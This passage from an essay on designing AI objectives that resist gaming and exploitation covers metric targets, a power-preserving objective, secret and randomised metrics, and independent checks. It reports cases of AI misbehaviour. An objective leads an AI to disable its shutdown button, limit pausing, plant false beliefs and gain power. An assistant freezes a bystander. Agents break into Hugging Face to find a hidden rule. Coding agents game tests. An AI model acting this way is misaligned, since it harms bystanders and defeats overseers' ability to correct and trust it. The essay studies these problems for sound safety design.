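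Designers can also set a target instead of asking for a maximum. Manheim suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed number are less likely to steal credit or harass customers than those who earn more for every sale. But a limit can become a target. Airlines that had to log their crews' hours, for example, tried to schedule them up to the legal maximum. Setting a target also doesn't change the definition of what counts. If the beneficiary AI had to help ten beneficiaries as cheaply as possible, it would pick ten borderline cases for a total of 5.

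### Fewer arbitrary terms

Every patch adds a definition and a weight that somebody could exploit, so a designer might instead derive the whole objective from a few stated principles. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, attempt this for an AI that manages people's power, by which they mean the capability to attain a wide range of goals. The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. For each person and each possible goal, it estimates the probability *C* that the person would attain the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power *I* and the power *P* of the whole group are then

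*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ* and *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the first sum runs over goals and the second over people. Someone who can attain any one of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such goals has 3 bits.

These formulas follow from axioms, each of which excludes some simpler objective. One axiom is a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes. Adding up the probabilities gives both people a total of 2. The axiom requires the first person to have more power, so *ζ* must be greater than 1. With *ζ* = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has none.

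Another axiom requires the group's power to rise when some power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. This rules out adding up everyone's power, since the total is 4 bits whether two people have 3 bits and 1 bit or 2 bits each. With *ξ* = 1, the unequal pair scores 0.68 and the equal pair scores 1.

A third axiom says that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Suppose two people each have 1 bit of power. With *ξ* = 1, an AI can't justify taking one person's bit by giving the other more power, however much it gives. With *ξ* = 2 the same holds for gains to three other people, and with *ξ* = 3 for gains to seven. Gains to a large enough group can still outweigh one person's loss.

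The axioms replace some arbitrary choices. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham called their use of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". In the 2026 version, the logarithm follows from an axiom that a person's power in two unrelated situations should add up. Anyone who disputes the formula can now see which principle they would have to reject.

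Other choices remain pragmatic. The axioms for *C* allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest. The axioms also permit three ways to combine power across time and three ways to combine it across uncertain futures. In each case, Heitzig and Potham choose the one that rewards steadiness or predictability. Someone also has to set seven numbers, including *ζ* and *ξ*.

The formulas also depend on a list of possible goals and a list of people, and each seems to leave an opening. Another axiom makes all goals count equally, so a person who can choose between eight colours of the same hat has 3 bits of power, while one who can accept or refuse an operation has 1 bit. An AI could therefore raise its score by offering trivial choices, unless the list of goals groups them together. The AI's score also rises if a person is removed from the list of people, because two people with 2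 bits each have a group score of 1, but either of them alone would score 2. Heitzig and Potham expect very large applications to face problems over who counts as human. The dispute about beneficiaries raised the same issue, but here the incentive is to count fewer people.

The AI is designed not to maximise its objective fully, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. It chooses actions at random, with a probability proportional to 2^(*βQ*), where *Q* is an action's value in bits and *β* sets how strongly the AI favours better actions. This is softer than maximising but, unlike a quantilizer, doesn't cap how much more likely a high-scoring action can become. With *β* = 1, an exploit that appears 20 bits better than each of a million ordinary actions would still be chosen about half the time.

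In simple models, such an AI has several attractive incentives. For example, if a person gives a mistaken command 10% of the time, the AI may ask for one confirmation before it does something irreversible. But Heitzig and Potham also concede some incentives that people may not want:

- The AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because its help adds to human power. It will normally let people pause it, but not if they would do so too often or rely on it too heavily.
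- It may give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would make everyone less able to attain their goals.
- It may gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

They are unsure whether these are faults, since the AI would act this way only when it increased human power as measured by the objective, but that offers little reassurance if the measure is wrong. Among other remedies, they propose an extra penalty when people's beliefs about each other differ from the AI's own model, which would be another patch term. They also call for thorough independent attempts to break the approach. The approach protects more against the optimiser than against outsiders, who could still try to influence the two lists or the AI's model of how people behave. They have analysed only small models, so its effect on performance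 is unknown, but an AI that ignores what people currently want will presumably be less helpful with specific tasks.

Helping one person can reduce another's influence, so it matters to consider everyone's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They measured a person's empowerment by how much information the person's actions give about the state of the grid three steps later. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Neither kind took the bystander into account. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

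| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any fall, so an assistant that helped and hindered the bystander equally often would score 50%. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to do harm, but the 96% is much stronger evidence. The assistant learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, probably because those movements interfered with the user's goal. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped behind a box because freeing them would not help the user.

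Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. They gave the two people equal weight, which is a contested judgment because, as they note, there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

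### Metrics that are harder to predict

Outsiders can target a scoring rule more easily if they know it. Manheim discusses four ways to make such targeting harder, each with drawbacks.

**Secrecy** hides the metric from the people it measures, as with exam questions. It works best for a metric that is used once and then replaced, because people gradually infer a metric from the rewards they receive. Suppose the beneficiary AI's designers draw a secret cut-off at random from between 0.4 and 0.6. A case that scores 0.51 now has only a 55% chance of passing. But if the cut-off stays the same, the owner can offer five cases with different scores in turn and use the AI's decisions to find the cut-off to within 0.01.

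**Randomisation** leaves part of the rule to chance, such as the weights on several measures. If the designers draw a new cut-off for every case, the owner can't learn it by probing. The owner can still raise every case to 0.6, though, so the attack is harder but still possible. Two identical cases may also be treated differently, and Manheim warns that people tend to see this as unfair. Random weights also match the designers' real priorities less well than chosen ones.

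**Diversification** means adding more measures. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science and art, and even a crude measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. But more measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them. Testing students in extra subjects, for example, doesn't stop them from cheating. Designers also have to defend each new measure.

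**After-the-fact specification** means choosing the metric once people have acted, so that the designers can ignore or punish any gaming they see. This risks favouritism. Manheim suggests announcing a set of measures in advance and having an uninvolved third party decide afterwards only which to drop or reweight. Feedback still comes late, so it is less useful to people trying to improve.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses an economic model to help explain when an opaque rule works. In the model, a worker privately knows which of two tasks is easier for him, and his employer wants him to do both. If the worker is unsure how much each task will count towards his pay, he divides his effort more evenly but bears more risk. Opacity is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together, the worker only slightly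 prefers one to the other, and he strongly dislikes risk.

A worker's dislike of risk matters when the weights are random. Suppose he has ten hours, and a coin toss will decide which of two tasks earns him 1 per hour. If he cares only about average pay, he expects 5 however he divides his time, so even a slight preference for the easier task will lead him to spend all ten hours on it. If he values pay by its square root, an even split is worth 2.24 to him and working on just one task is worth 1.58 on average, so he will split his time. An AI trained to maximise its average reward is like the worker who cares only about average pay. For such an AI, random weights have the same effect as training on the average of the possible rules, and that average can be just as exploitable.

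Another reason secrecy is weak against an optimiser is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, even if the model has never seen the rule. A capable agent may also search for the rule, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did. These methods therefore mainly defend against outsiders with limited opportunities to probe.

Hiding a rule from an adversary is also different from putting uncertainty in the objective. With a secret cut-off, the designers have still settled who counts as a beneficiary. Secrecy doesn't help if that definition is wrong, and an AI that knows the cut-off will exploit it as before. If the designers instead use two weighted readings, they admit that the question is open, and they can publish both the readings and the weights. An owner who knows all of this still can't sell the AI a single openly borderline case, provided the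 AI follows the best-worst-case rule. Designers can also combine the two approaches.

### Independent evidence

A check is useful only if its errors differ from the score's. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good options, the highest score overstates its option's value by 3.24 on average. A second measure with unrelated errors of the same size will give that option the right value on average. If the two measures' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will overstate the value by 1.62 on average, and if the correlation is 0.9, by 2.92. The diagnostic in the legal-reasoning study was an extreme case, because it shared all its features with the proxy.

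Wahi distinguishes independent test cases from independent judges, which people often confuse. New test cases can reveal that a system has memorised the old answers, but if the same judge scores them, they can't reveal that the system has learned to use phrases that judge rewards. A second judge can reveal this, but may miss the memorised answers if the test cases stay the same. Since judges often share errors, designers should also test whether an exploit that raises one judge's score raises the other's.

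A protected test becomes less independent as developers use it. Developers who try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best on the test have optimised against it, like the companies that published only their best result on Chatbot Arena. Even summary results reveal information about the test if developers repeatedly use them to choose which version to keep. Wahi therefore recommends a final set of cases that nobody has used during development, which means setting aside data that could otherwise have improved the system.

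Checks that run something, such as a program's tests, are harder to fool with persuasive wording than a judge is. In a system that Wahi built to review changes to prompts, mechanical checks could reject a change that an AI reviewer had approved, and testing the system after a change could reveal damage that the reviewer had missed. But such a check covers only what it runs. A parser can confirm that an answer has the right format while providing almost no evidence that it is correct, and tests may not measure how much memory a program uses. The coding agents that passed contradictory tests by violating the specification also show that an optimiser can attack the check itself. The AI must therefore be unable to tamper with the check, which may mean taking away tools that it could have put to good use.

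Outcomes are better evidence than test results when people can observe them, but they tend to arrive late and have many causes. Manheim points out that people often use early results instead, without understanding how these relate to the final goal, which makes the outcome measure another proxy.

The beneficiary AI could send an inspector to some of the cases before paying for them. Suppose it is about to help ten apparently clear cases, and the owner has forged the records of five. An inspector who visits three at random will find at least one forgery 92% of the time. If only one record is false, the chance falls to 30%. At a cost of 1 per visit, three visits would use 3% of the budget. Inspection protects against a forger in a way that no change to the weights could, provided that the inspector doesn't rely on the owner's records or take the owner's money. A visit can reveal that a case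 recorded as 0.9 really scores 0.3, but it won't settle whether a case that really scores 0.51 is a beneficiary.
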